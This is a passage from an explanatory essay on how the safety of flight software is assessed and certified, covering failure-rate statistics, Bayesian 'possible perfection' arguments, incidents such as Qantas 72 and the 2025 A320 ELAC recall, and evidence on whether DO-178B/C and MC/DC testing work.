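The number of crashes needed depends on how much each fault contributes to the failure rate. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which testers repeatedly ran six programs until they failed and then repaired them. In one program, each repair cut the failure rate to roughly a quarter of its previous level. At that pace, reducing the rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ per hour would take five crashes. Those crashes would take about 380 million flight hours, or 25 years, to occur, and most of that time would be spent waiting for the fifth. At the other five programs' rates of improvement, the same reduction would take between two and thirteen crashes.

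Now suppose the danger comes from 44 of Adams's 5,000-year faults, which together produce a rate of about 10⁻⁶. A single remaining fault would keep the software above the limit, so engineers would have to remove all 44, each after it had caused a crash. This would take about 13 years and, with 150 people on each aircraft, kill 6,600 people. If one repair in ten introduced another fault of the same kind, the expected number of crashes would rise to about 49.

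These totals cover one failure condition, and an aircraft may have several that software can cause. The last assumption makes the result too pessimistic, because incidents reveal some faults before anyone dies, while the assumption of perfect repairs makes it too optimistic.

Even after the last crash, nobody would know that the software had reached the target, because the final repair would have created a slightly different program with no service record. To show with 95% confidence that this program met the target, the fleet would need to fly three billion hours without a failure, which would take 200 years.

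### Possible perfection

Regulators approve flight software, so they must be relying on something other than a measured failure rate. The permitted rate is 10⁻⁵ per hour for a major failure condition, 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous one and 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic one. When a failure would be more serious, developers have to produce more evidence that the software is correct, but they don't have to measure a lower failure rate. Rushby finds this puzzling, because it isn't obvious why more evidence of correctness should make failures rarer.

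*Assessing the Risk due to Software Faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) and separate work by Littlewood proposed treating the evidence as support for the belief that the software contains no dangerous fault at all. Software is perfect in this sense if it will never cause a safety failure, however long it runs. Perfection is more demanding than correctness, which only means matching the written requirements. The spoiler code that kept the panels down on a wet runway was correct but not perfect.

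An assessor can't be certain that software is perfect but can give a probability that it is. Rushby calls this possible perfection and uses it to estimate the chance of failure in three steps. In the formulas, the vertical bar means "given that the software is".

1. The software is either perfect or imperfect, so P(failure) = P(failure | perfect) × P(perfect) + P(failure | imperfect) × P(imperfect).
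2. Perfect software never fails, so the first product is zero.
3. If the assessor uses cautious, high estimates for the remaining two numbers, P(failure) is at most P(imperfect) × P(failure | imperfect).

Assessors can reduce the first number by checking how the software was developed and the second by testing it. Nuclear regulators assume that protection-system software is imperfect, so they set P(imperfect) at 1 and typically require enough testing to show a failure probability below 10⁻³ each time the system has to act. If they accepted that careful development had reduced P(imperfect) to 0.1, tests showing 10⁻² would give the same result at much lower cost.

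Aviation regulators in effect assume that imperfect software will fail, which sets P(failure | imperfect) at 1. They therefore rely entirely on development assurance to show that the software has no dangerous faults. To reach 10⁻⁹, they would have to believe that Level A software had only about a one-in-a-billion chance of containing such a fault.

Rushby doubts that DO-178B achieves this. Software had contributed to one accident with serious injuries and to several incidents, and the programs involved had flown far fewer than a billion hours. Rushby takes this to suggest a failure rate of around 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse. Manufacturers also test complete systems and aircraft on a huge scale, though they claim no credit for this under DO-178B. Rushby thinks this testing could plausibly show that P(failure | imperfect) is below 10⁻³. Dividing 10⁻⁷ by 10⁻³ gives 10⁻⁴, so Level A may reduce the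 chance of imperfection only to about one in 10,000.

Both inputs are rough guesses, and the true figure could easily be worse. If testing had reduced the failure rate of imperfect software to 10⁻⁵, the same overall failure rate would imply a 1% chance of imperfection. A rate of one imperfect program in 10,000 is also hard to reconcile with several known failures, unless the industry has written tens of thousands of programs to this standard. In later work, Rushby and others illustrate the argument with a 1% or even a 10% chance of a fault.

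### A floor that does not sink

Even a 10% chance of a fault is more reassuring than it sounds, because the other 90% does not wear away with use. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, show this with a short formula. Let p be the probability that the software is fault-free, which here means the same as perfect. Let q be its chance of failing on any one flight if it does have a fault. Then the chance of getting through n flights without a failure is

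p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ

As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero but p stays the same. If p is 0.9, there is at least a 90% chance that the software will never cause a catastrophe, whether the fleet makes a million flights or a billion. By contrast, an assessor who knew only that a program failed on average once in ten million flights would give it almost no chance of getting through 100 million without a failure.

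Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, argue that 90% confidence that the software has no faults would literally satisfy the rule that a catastrophic failure should not be expected during the life of the fleet, but should not be enough for approval. If faulty software failed on one flight in a hundred, the 10% chance of a fault would give passengers on the first flight a one in a thousand chance of disaster. Regulators therefore also need evidence that the software would rarely fail even if it had a fault, and flights without failures can provide it.

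To use those flights, an assessor would normally have to say how likely each possible value of q was. Strigini and Povyakalo doubt that experts can do this. People judge probabilities well when they get quick feedback, as weather forecasters do, but nobody gets quick feedback on very rare software failures.

They solve this by assuming the value of q that gives the most pessimistic prediction. That value lies between the extremes, because software that failed often would already have done so, and software that almost never fails poses little danger. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that no more complicated set of beliefs about q would give a more pessimistic prediction. This is an example of conservative Bayesian inference, in which an assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, updates them as new evidence arrives, and takes the most pessimistic result consistent with them.

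Suppose the fleet has completed T flights without a failure, and let x be the chance that faulty software would have managed this. The chance of another T flights without a failure is then

[p + (1 − p)x²] ÷ [p + (1 − p)x]

If p is 0.5, this has a minimum of 83%, when x is about 0.41. The table gives similar calculations for longer periods. The first row uses Littlewood and Strigini's assessor with no opinion, and the other rows show the worst case for each starting belief.

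| Belief before service that the software is fault-free | Chance of no failure in the next T flights | In the next 10T flights | Over an unlimited number of flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with all failure rates equally plausible | 50% | 9% | 0% |
| 50% | 83% | 60% | 50% |
| 90% | 97% | 93% | 90% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99% |

Rushby and colleagues believe this explains how certification can work in practice. An airliner type may make between 100 million and a billion flights, while flight tests before approval provide only about a thousand. For values of p above 0.9, they calculate that there must be at least a tenth as many past flights as future flights being predicted. A thousand test flights are therefore too few to support a forecast for the type's whole life, but enough to support one for the first six months, when perhaps a dozen aircraft each make four flights a day, or about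 9,000 in all. If none of those flights has a failure, they support a forecast for a larger fleet over the next six months, and so on.

In this account, confidence grows through flights without failures. A single failure caused by a software fault would reduce the probability of perfection to zero and remove the floor. Strigini and Povyakalo expect that engineers would then withdraw the product, repair it and make a new argument for what is now a new program. The repair may well improve the software, but the earlier record is no longer direct evidence for it. Later researchers have found ways to carry over some of that record if the assessor can justify believing that the change improved the software.

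### What the argument has to assume

The argument offers less protection to the first passengers than to later ones. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) considers an assessor who is 99% sure that the chance of an accident is at most 10⁻⁹ per flight, but thinks it could be as high as 10⁻³ if that claim is wrong. The highest risk the assessor should allow for is 0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³, or about 10⁻⁵ per flight, which is 10,000 times the claimed figure. Almost all of this risk comes from the 1% chance that the claim is wrong, so tightening the claim from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹⁰ would make no noticeable difference.

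*Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) suggests that backup claims would help more. An assessor might have separate evidence that the risk is no worse than 10⁻⁴ even if the main analysis is mistaken. A simple monitor like the one that cuts hydraulic power to the spoilers could supply such evidence.

The calculations also assume that flights are independent samples of the same conditions, but a thousand flights in good weather on familiar routes may repeat much the same test. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, warn that small departures from independence can change the results considerably, and that a belief that is cautious for one prediction may be optimistic for another.

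Operating records can also mislead when they lack detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies software that decides whether a self-driving car needs emergency intervention. If the records count failures without distinguishing false alarms from missed dangers, even an assessor who tries to use them cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

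The hardest number to justify is p. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest that a developer could point to similar products that have proved fault-free, or to evidence that its checks catch nearly all faults. But long service without trouble can only make it likely that an earlier product was fault-free, and the next product may differ in ways that matter. Strigini and Povyakalo show that the argument can still work if the earlier products were only very close to fault-free, but they acknowledge that few organisations have collected the necessary data.

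Rushby and colleagues proposed asking certifiers to consider 100 systems that had met a given group of DO-178C objectives and estimate how many might ever fail because of the kind of flaw those objectives target. They also proposed counting the systems in service that had never failed that way. Both were plans for research, so their paper contains no measured value of p for any software level. The second plan would make confidence in new software depend partly on experience with old software. Downer answers the puzzle in a similar way, by arguing that manufacturers rely on the service records of designs they change very little.

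## How good is the safety record of flight software?

People usually sum up flight software's service record by saying that it has never caused an airliner to crash. Whether this is true depends on what counts as a crash and, even more, on what counts as a software fault.

### Three versions of the claim

Rushby wrote that "no crash in passenger service has been ascribed to software error", but the claim covers only airlines and airspace that meet the standards of North America and Western Europe, and Rushby adds that there have been lesser accidents and incidents. In *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (2014), Dewi Daniels, who helped write DO-178C, wrote that "no hull loss accidents in passenger service have been ascribed to software failure", with more than 22,000 jets in service. Daniels found this comforting but surprising, since nobody had published data on how well the standard worked.

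The claim has since appeared in writing about AI. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a statistical method for certifying AI systems and cites aviation as the example to follow. It reports "no recorded commercial aircraft crashes attributed to a failure in software", but only for software "developed and certified under this standard" (DO-178).

A hull loss is an accident that destroys an aircraft or damages it beyond economical repair. Daniels's version therefore leaves out any accident after which the aircraft flies again, however many people were hurt. The word "crash" in the other two versions has much the same effect. All three also leave out military aircraft, such as the Airbus A400M transport that crashed on a test flight near Seville in May 2015, killing four people, after a software installation had wiped data that the computers on three of its engines needed.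 They leave out software on the ground as well. Rushby mentions the 1997 crash of Korean Air flight 801 in Guam, which investigators blamed partly on a wrongly configured database in a ground system, but this isn't an exception to the claim because the database was not on the aircraft.

The most important words are "ascribed" and "attributed", because investigators usually name several causes and contributing factors, and somebody has to decide which of them to attribute an accident to. "Software failure" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a program violated its requirements, or that it followed them and the result was dangerous. Daniels evidently means the first, because the same paper mentions a landing at Warsaw in which an A320's software followed its requirements and the aircraft ran off the runway, killing two people and destroying the aircraft.

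### Warsaw, 1993

Lufthansa flight 2904 landed at Warsaw on 14 September 1993 in heavy rain, with 70 people on board. Controllers had warned of wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, so the pilots approached faster than usual and banked slightly to allow for a crosswind. By the time they landed, the wind was behind them. The aircraft touched down late, on its right wheels first, and the left landing gear did not take weight until about nine seconds later.

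The A320's ground spoilers followed much the same rule as the invented requirement H1, and they failed in the same way. They stayed down at first because one landing gear leg was barely loaded and the wheels were sliding over the water. The thrust reversers, which direct engine thrust forwards to slow the aircraft, needed weight on both legs, so they did not work at first either. The pilots could not override the logic. The A320 ran off the end of the runway, hit an embankment and caught fire, and a pilot and a passenger died.

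The Polish investigators named the crew's decisions after the wind shear warning as the main cause. They also found that the aircraft's design limited the crew's use of the brakes. Airbus later reduced the weight each leg had to carry before the system registered a landing. So software contributed to a fatal hull loss in passenger service at Warsaw. The accident stays out of the count only because the investigators attributed it mainly to the crew and the software met its requirements.

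### Malaysia Airlines 124, 2005

On 1 August 2005 a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 was climbing out of Perth on its way to Kuala Lumpur. At about 38,000 feet the speed display showed that the aircraft was both close to its maximum speed and about to stall. The nose then rose, the aircraft climbed to about 41,000 feet, and its indicated speed fell from 270 knots to 158.

In the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigation report *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007), the captain describes disconnecting the autopilot and lowering the nose, but the automatic throttle added power and the nose rose again. The captain later tried each of the two autopilots, and both times the aircraft banked and pitched down. The captain then flew back to Perth by hand and landed without injuries.

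The false readings came from the air data inertial reference unit (ADIRU), which measures the aircraft's speed and motion and sends the results to the flight control computers. It contained six accelerometers. One had failed in June 2001 in an unusual way, producing high readings instead of dropping to zero, and the software had stopped using it. The unit could tolerate failed parts, so the airline was allowed to leave it in place. Over the next four years, crews switched the aircraft's power off and on many times. In August 2005 a second accelerometer failed, and a hidden software flaw let the unit start using the one that had failed in 2001 again. About a second after the second failure, the aircraft began to pitch up.

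This took a rare combination of events. The manufacturer found four other units in which two accelerometers had failed, and none of them had sent false data. The 777 also had some protection against a faulty ADIRU. Its main flight computer compared the ADIRU's readings with those from a separate backup unit, which made the first pitch-up less severe.

The FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive requiring airlines to replace the software, according to RVS's *B777, anomalous flight behavior and partial Loss of Control, off Perth*, an entry in safety researcher Peter Ladkin's collection of computer-related incidents. According to FlightGlobal, this meant reinstalling an older version. Yet the NASA paper *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software* traces the flaw to the original ADIRU software, where testing had missed it. Both accounts can be right if some other part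 of the older version kept the flaw from taking effect until a later update exposed it.

### Qantas 72, 2008

Three years later, an ADIRU of a different make started a more harmful sequence of events. On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth, was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three ADIRUs began sending brief, wildly wrong values, called spikes. Two minutes later, the flight control computers pushed the nose down. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) explains why the two working ADIRUs did not prevent this.

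The computers normally compared the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, from all three units and used the average of the first two. If either of those two differed sharply from the others, the computers ignored the new data and used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. This worked for almost every kind of bad data, but when a second spike arrived 1.2 seconds after the first, the computers accepted it and reacted as though the nose were dangerously high.

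The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone who wasn't wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. A second, weaker command followed less than three minutes later. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. Rushby's estimate of how often flight software fails counts several incidents but only this one accident.

Airbus first gave crews a procedure for dealing with a similar ADIRU failure, then redesigned how its computers handled the data. The ADIRU's manufacturer made the unit better at detecting the problem, but nobody established what had triggered the failure.

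The ATSB considered it very unlikely that the same flaw could have caused a worse outcome, so it graded the event hazardous rather than catastrophic. It also found that the flaw was within the permitted failure rate, because this was the only such event in more than 28 million flight hours on A330s and A340s. That is about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, against a limit of 10⁻⁷. But with only one event, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate, calculated the same way as for the earlier tests, is 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, which is over the limit.

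Airbus developed this flight control system in 1991 and 1992, and DO-178B did not appear until December 1992. So neither the flaw nor the A330's long record without a software crash is straightforward evidence about DO-178B.

### JetBlue 1230 and the A320 recall

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230, an A320 flying from Cancún to Newark, was cruising at 35,000 feet in clear, smooth air when its nose dropped without any command from the pilots. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the descent after four or five seconds. According to preliminary findings by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reproduced on the search site NTSB Reports (2025), the aircraft lost only about 100 feet. Four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa.

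Two elevator aileron computers (ELACs) control the surfaces that raise or lower an A320's nose and bank its wings. On 30 October 2025, the nose of a JetBlue A320 dropped near Tampa. JetBlue's mechanics identified the second ELAC as the cause in a report to the FAA, which appears in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French investigators at BEA, adds that the nose probably dropped while control was switching between the two computers.

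Airbus concluded that the weakness was in one type of ELAC running software version L104. On 28 November it told airlines to return to the previous version, L103+. EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive* (2025) made this compulsory before an aircraft's next flight, except for up to three flights without passengers to reach a maintenance site. EASA warned that, in the worst case, the computer could move the elevators far enough to exceed the aircraft's structural limits.

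About 6,000 aircraft were affected worldwide. Kammel and Philip (2025), in *Airbus Warns A320 Fleet Needs Software Fix After Incident*, reported that most needed only a simple update from the cockpit, but about 1,000 were older models. In the United States, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covered 2,007 aircraft, of which about 550 might need the change, and allowed three hours of labour for each. The work went quickly, and by 1 December fewer than 100 of the 6,000 were still waiting, according to Flying's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*.

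The trigger for the failure is still disputed. Airbus (2025) announced that "intense solar radiation" could corrupt data that the flight controls need. But SIDC's *Single Event Upset*, from Belgium's solar monitoring centre, points out that no burst of high-energy particles from the Sun was under way on 30 October. A large solar storm occurred on 11 and 12 November, too late to explain the incident. The centre thinks a cosmic ray from outside the solar system is more likely. Either source can cause a single event upset, in which one particle hits a chip and changes a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse. Airbus reached this explanation after tests on a simulator fitted with real aircraft parts ruled out every other scenario it had considered.

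The particle's source matters little in judging the software, because particles strike aircraft electronics whether or not the sun is active, and designers have known about them for decades. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, explains that airliners rely mainly on redundancy, so that two healthy computers can outvote one that has been hit. When Daniels worked on the landing gear of the Airbus A380, EASA also required protection in the software, so the program kept three copies of all critical data and could repair a damaged one. Daniels suspects that L104 added a function that lacked this kind of protection and that the other computers did not cross-check. Because the failure came so soon after the new version, he infers that upsets are fairly common and that most designs cope with them.

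In a mailing-list exchange among safety engineers (Daniels, 2025, *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*), Ladkin was astonished that the developers had got the system right, developed it further and then got it wrong. The exchange also includes a statement by Thales, which makes the computer, that the function in question depended on software Thales was not responsible for. The NTSB's preliminary findings mention only Airbus's "concern with ELAC software design" as a possible contributing factor. The investigation was still open in May 2026, and the NTSB has not named a cause.

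### Wrong requirements or wrong code?

Rushby concluded from incident reports and anecdotal evidence that essentially all failures of flight software come from faulty requirements and none from programming errors. Daniels claimed more cautiously in 2014 that in most of the incidents in Ladkin's collection, the software met its requirements, but the requirements were unsafe in some situation that nobody had foreseen. Very few incidents seemed to involve software that violated its requirements. The two findings are not independent, because Rushby relied partly on a list that Daniels had drawn from the same collection.

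Warsaw and Qantas 72 both fit the pattern. In the Qantas case, Airbus's engineers had chosen to use a remembered value for 1.2 seconds, and the reviews, tests and simulations meant to check the system's requirements did not reveal the danger. Another of Rushby's cases is a Boeing 747 that took off from Johannesburg in 2009. False signals that the thrust reversers had unlatched caused the aircraft to retract its slats during takeoff. Slats are panels at the front of the wing that provide the extra lift needed at low speed.

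The 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, are by far the most serious examples. The software that pushed the nose down did what Boeing had specified, but the specification was unsafe because it let the software act repeatedly on readings from a single sensor. Rushby and Daniels wrote before these crashes, but Levy and Perl wrote after them, so Levy and Perl's claim holds only if a "failure in software" means a departure from the software's requirements.

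Malaysia 124 is harder to classify. The ATSB says the ADIRU's checks were meant to ensure that only working sensors contributed to its output, but the program used a sensor it had already rejected. If a written requirement covered that situation, the program violated it, and Rushby's "none" is wrong. If nobody had specified what should happen when a second sensor failed after the power was switched off and on, a requirement was missing. The ATSB's term, "latent software anomaly", could describe either case. Rushby cites the incident, so he presumably saw it as a failure of requirements.

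Low-level requirements for flight software are nearly as detailed as code, so a detailed design mistake that many software companies would call a bug can count as a requirements error in aviation. This reduces the number of recorded programming errors without making the software any safer.

The A320 recall is also hard to classify. If Daniels's guess about L104 is correct, the developers may have failed to require protection for the new function's data, or may have required it but not provided it. In either case, regulators had published guidance on single event upsets years earlier, so the hazard was foreseen, unlike the combination of wind and water at Warsaw.

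Rushby acknowledges that companies don't publish their internal data on faults, which is another reason to doubt the word "none". Outsiders usually learn about a flaw only after it has contributed to an incident serious enough to investigate. Errors certainly remain in finished code. Daniels cites an analysis of software for the C-130J, a military transport aircraft, in which even the best programming language averaged one anomaly per 250 lines. Most of these are probably harmless, but they show that aircraft software can contain many coding errors even if few appear in accident reports.

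Airlines also encounter faults that never lead to an accident report. In 2026 the FAA investigated a fault in some 737 MAX aircraft that could switch off automated flight guidance during an aborted landing (CBS News, *FAA investigates software glitch in some Boeing 737 Max jets*). It decided that the fault was not a safety hazard (Johnsson, 2026, *FAA finds Boeing 737 software issue isn't a safety hazard*). But the fault was one of many, and US airlines had been avoiding updates to the aircraft's flight management software because of its bugs (Ostrower, 2026, *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing's latest 737 Max software versions*).

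Researchers could settle much of this with a systematic study, for example by sorting the faults behind every airworthiness directive that ordered a software change into wrong requirements and wrong code. No such study seems to exist. Ladkin's collection contains only incidents that became public, so it is not a representative sample. The evidence suggests that wrong requirements caused most of the known serious failures, but it does not show that coding errors never cause them.

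### Counting narrowly and broadly

The cases come out differently depending on whether one looks at the damage or at the software's requirements.

| Event | Aircraft destroyed | Deaths | People injured, where nobody died | Did the software break its requirements? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lufthansa 2904, 1993 | Yes | 2 | – | No |
| Malaysia Airlines 124, 2005 | No | 0 | 0 | Possibly |
| Qantas 72, 2008 | No | 0 | At least 119 | No |
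| 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | Yes, two | 346 | – | No |
| JetBlue 1230, 2025 | No | 0 | 22 | Not yet known |

A narrow definition counts only accidents in which software failed to meet its requirements and the aircraft was lost. None of these events meets both conditions, and neither Rushby nor Daniels knew of any other that did. If the 22,000 jets in Daniels's paper each flew about 2,500 hours a year, they would fly a billion hours in 18 years. A billion hours without such an accident would show, with 95% confidence, that the average rate was below about three accidents per billion hours for all the software on an aircraft combined.

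That average is a poor guide to any particular program, especially a new one. It combines software that has flown for decades with software that airlines installed last month, and many older jets have little software that could cause a crash. Both 737 MAX crashes happened within two years of the aircraft entering service, and the A320's L104 software was a recent update.

A broad definition counts any accident to which the software's behaviour contributed, even if the software met its requirements. At least three fatal airliner crashes, which killed 348 people, fit this definition. The count has no obvious upper limit, because investigators can find that software played some part in many accidents on modern aircraft. But passengers have more reason to care about this count than the narrow one, since a mistake in the requirements endangers them as much as a mistake in the code.

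Even the broad count does not measure the software alone. Daniels worries that aircraft have depended less on automation than people suppose, because pilots have stepped in when it failed, as the captain of the Malaysian 777 did. Some flaws would look much worse if no crew could take over. The count also leaves out the accidents that software has prevented. Rushby credits the largest recent improvement in aviation safety to a warning system, possible only with software, that alerts pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. Such accidents once caused half of all aviation deaths, and the system has largely eliminated them.

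## Is the standard what makes flight software safe?

It is hard to tell whether DO-178B and DO-178C are responsible for the good service record of flight software, though many people in aviation credit them with it. Finding out would require comparing software written under the standard with software that similar companies wrote for similar aircraft without it. DO-178B became the norm for civil aircraft worldwide, so there is little software of the second kind.

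*Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a report from the US National Research Council, found that flight software had fared better than software in medical devices, for which there was no uniform standard. Between 1992 and 1998, faulty software caused 242 of 3,140 medical device recalls, and in 192 of those, developers had introduced the defect while maintaining the software. But about 15,000 firms make medical devices, many of them small, while a few large companies with long experience make most flight software. The report concluded that aviation's record "is not in itself evidence" that the processes in DO-178B are necessary or cost-effective.

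Computer security offers an example of certification that achieved little. Microsoft spent many millions of dollars having Windows 2000 evaluated under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying software security. Its successor, Windows Server 2003, had about half the rate of critical vulnerabilities of Windows 2000 before it had been evaluated. Microsoft's developers had used more practical methods, such as working out how attackers might get in and running tools that search code for errors.

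### Faults in approved code

Some direct evidence about DO-178B comes from a 2003 article in the defence software journal CrossTalk by Andy German, an engineer at the British company QinetiQ. German wrote about static analysis of military aircraft software, which means examining the code without running it, for example to find a variable that the program reads before giving it a value. The programs ranged from 3,000 to 300,000 lines and did jobs such as controlling engines and anti-skid brakes. Daniels attributes the results to the C-130J transport aircraft, but German combined data from various programs and mentioned the C-130J only in the reference list.

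| Programming language | Average lines of code per anomaly | Average anomalies per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| C | 6 to 38 | 26 to 167 |
| Pascal | 20 | 50 |
| Ada | 40 | 25 |
| PLM | 50 | 20 |
| Lucol | 80 | 12.5 |
| SPARK | 250 | 4 |

About 1% of the anomalies had implications for safety. An average Ada program of 100,000 lines would contain 2,500 anomalies, and about 25 of them would affect safety if that share applied to every language.

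German found no discernible difference in anomaly rates between software approved at Level A and at Level B. The National Research Council committee, citing an earlier version of the study, inferred that MC/DC did little to help developers find serious defects, since MC/DC was the main requirement that Level A added to Level B.

The evidence doesn't support that inference. German published no figures for this comparison, so readers can't tell how large a difference the analysis might have missed. Level A programs may also be harder to write, in which case equal anomaly rates could mean that the extra checking compensated for the difficulty. Because the two levels share almost all their objectives, the comparison also can't show whether either is better than Level D or no standard at all.

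German also found surprising amounts of dead code, meaning code that can never run, in software developed to Levels A and B. This finding is harder to explain away. Rushby sees revealing such code as one purpose of MC/DC, so either the tests failed to expose it or developers left it in.

The choice of language, which DO-178B left to the developers, seems to have mattered much more than the choice between Levels A and B. SPARK is a restricted form of Ada without the features that make programs hard to analyse, and SPARK code had about 7 to 40 times fewer anomalies per line than C code. The teams that chose SPARK may also have been more careful in other ways, so the language may not explain the whole difference.

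### Do MC/DC tests find more faults?

MC/DC requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The National Research Council committee cites a survey, apparently one that NASA published in 1999, in which 59% of respondents said MC/DC rarely revealed errors and 12% said it never did. Three quarters found the cost and time substantial or nearly prohibitive.

Dupuy and Leveson (2000), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion*, applied MC/DC to about 6,000 lines of code that controlled the orientation of HETE-2, a science satellite. They first wrote tests from the requirements alone, which revealed several errors, including a threshold a thousand times too high. Then they measured which code the tests had missed and added more tests to satisfy MC/DC.

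The added tests found important errors that the first set had missed, and a weaker coverage criterion would also have missed some of them. The added tests took about 40% of the total testing time. Most of the code the first tests had not reached handled faults. For example, the satellite had two magnetometers, which measure magnetic fields, and the software could choose between them. Neither had failed during the first tests, so part of the code for choosing between them had never run.

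This is good evidence that MC/DC can find real faults, but Dupuy and Leveson acknowledge that one program is not enough for a firm conclusion. Their first set of tests also left out errors in the sensor data. DO-178B requires tests with abnormal inputs even at Level D, so a team following the standard would probably have found some of the same errors without MC/DC.

The value of MC/DC also depends on how programmers arrange the code. Suppose a programmer splits the spoiler decision from the earlier example into two lines:

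```
grounded = loaded || turning;
if (armed && grounded) command = RAISE;
```

The original decision needed four tests. If testers measure each of these lines separately, three are enough:

| Armed | Loaded | Turning | Grounded | Expected command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | No | Yes | Lower |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Raise |
| Yes | No | No | No | Lower |

"Loaded" is true only in the first test, when the spoilers are unarmed and must stay down anyway. So no test shows that weight on the landing gear can raise them, even though the program behaves exactly as it did before.

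Heimdahl, Whalen and Rajan (2008) studied this effect in *On MC/DC and implementation structure* by measuring how well MC/DC tests found faults in five industrial systems. They concluded that MC/DC was highly sensitive to code structure, and recommended applying it to a version of the code in which split decisions are recombined. Gay, Rajan and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on the Effectiveness of MC/DC*, add that splitting decisions makes testing cheaper but less effective, which gives developers a financial incentive to "cheat".

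### Verifying the same software to different levels

Daniels proposed an experiment that would test more of the standard at once. One team would verify existing software, such as the open-source security library OpenSSL, to Level D. Another would verify the same software to Level C, then do the extra work for Level B and finally Level A. The researchers would record the defects found at each level and the effort needed to find them.

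Daniels would have preferred to compare the service histories of programs approved at different levels, but doubted that companies had the data or would release it. The experiment doesn't need those histories. There would be a good case for paying for the Level A work if it found many serious defects that remained after Level B. If it found almost none in several programs, the money might do more good elsewhere.

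The experiment still could not show whether writing careful requirements first leads programmers to make fewer mistakes, because the software would already exist. The second team would also know the program better by the time it reached Level A, and might find defects for that reason alone. Counting defects would not show how often they would endanger an aircraft.

### Other explanations for the record

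Other kinds of software have also turned out better than experts feared. In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, Hoare (1996) tried to explain why. Hoare helped pioneer the use of mathematics to prove programs correct, and researchers in that field had expected large programs to be dangerously unreliable without such proofs. Yet software errors explained only about ten of the several thousand deaths that investigators had linked to dependence on computers.

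Hoare credited ordinary engineering methods with making software reliable. Managers insisted on design reviews, testers tried hard to make programs fail, and developers removed errors from products already in wide use. Programmers also over-engineered their code, such as by checking for situations that should never arise. Some of aviation's success may therefore be what competent engineers would have achieved under any sensible standard. However, DO-178B also requires reviews and planned tests, so his account supports much of the standard's content. Hoare's account surveys industry practice and does not measure how much each method contributed.

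Safety culture is another possible explanation. Rushby points out that relatively few companies develop aircraft systems and that most have long experience, so they may follow the standard's purpose as well as its wording. The National Research Council committee quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, who investigated the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Feynman was scathing about how NASA managed the shuttle's engines and boosters but admired its software work. A separate group looked for errors in the programs, and when it found one, engineers traced how it had arisen so they could avoid repeating it. The shuttle first flew in 1981, a year before the first version of DO-178 appeared, so this culture can't have come from the standard.

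But a standard can strengthen a company's culture. An engineer at a large computer company told the committee that once managers had to spend money on safety, they became more willing to consider better practices in general. If DO-178B has the same effect, then the standard deserves some of the credit that seems to belong to culture.

Aircraft manufacturers also supervise their suppliers closely, which makes them less likely to miss a danger that involves two companies' systems. Rushby warned in 2011 that manufacturers were outsourcing software to companies with no tradition of safety work and monitoring them less closely than before. That change could serve as a rough test. If the new suppliers met the same objectives but produced more dangerous faults, culture and supervision must have helped make the earlier software safe. Outsiders would need the companies' internal fault records to find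 out.

Airliners also change slowly. Major innovations come 10 or 20 years apart, so engineers face fewer unfamiliar problems, and they can learn from designs with long service records. Manufacturers also test complete aircraft extensively, and these tests may catch faults that the work required by DO-178B missed.

Pilots provide another layer of protection. In February 2005, a computer that managed fuel failed on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London. A backup computer was working, but faulty software logic left the failed one in charge. One engine lost power and another began to fluctuate, so the pilot diverted to Amsterdam and landed safely. *How did software get so reliable without proof?* (2020), a reply to Hoare's paper of the same title, makes a similar point about computer systems in general. Operators often keep these systems running, but Hoare's paper mentions them only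 as a source of error.

Daniels sees signs that this protection is weakening, and cites the 2009 crashes of Colgan Air flight 3407 and Air France flight 447 as evidence that crews are becoming less able to cope when automation fails. Rushby notes that military drones, which have no pilots on board, have a poor safety record. But they aren't certified to airliner standards either, so comparing them with airliners can't show how much pilots contribute to safety.

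### The argument that nobody wrote down

DO-178C does not explain how meeting its objectives makes software safe. In the Explicate '78 project, which began in 2012, Holloway and Graydon tried to reconstruct the explanation from the text. They wrote it as an assurance case, a structured argument that links a conclusion to evidence and gives a reason for each link. They kept to the standard's own words where they could, avoided guessing at the reasons behind it, and finished the argument before judging it.

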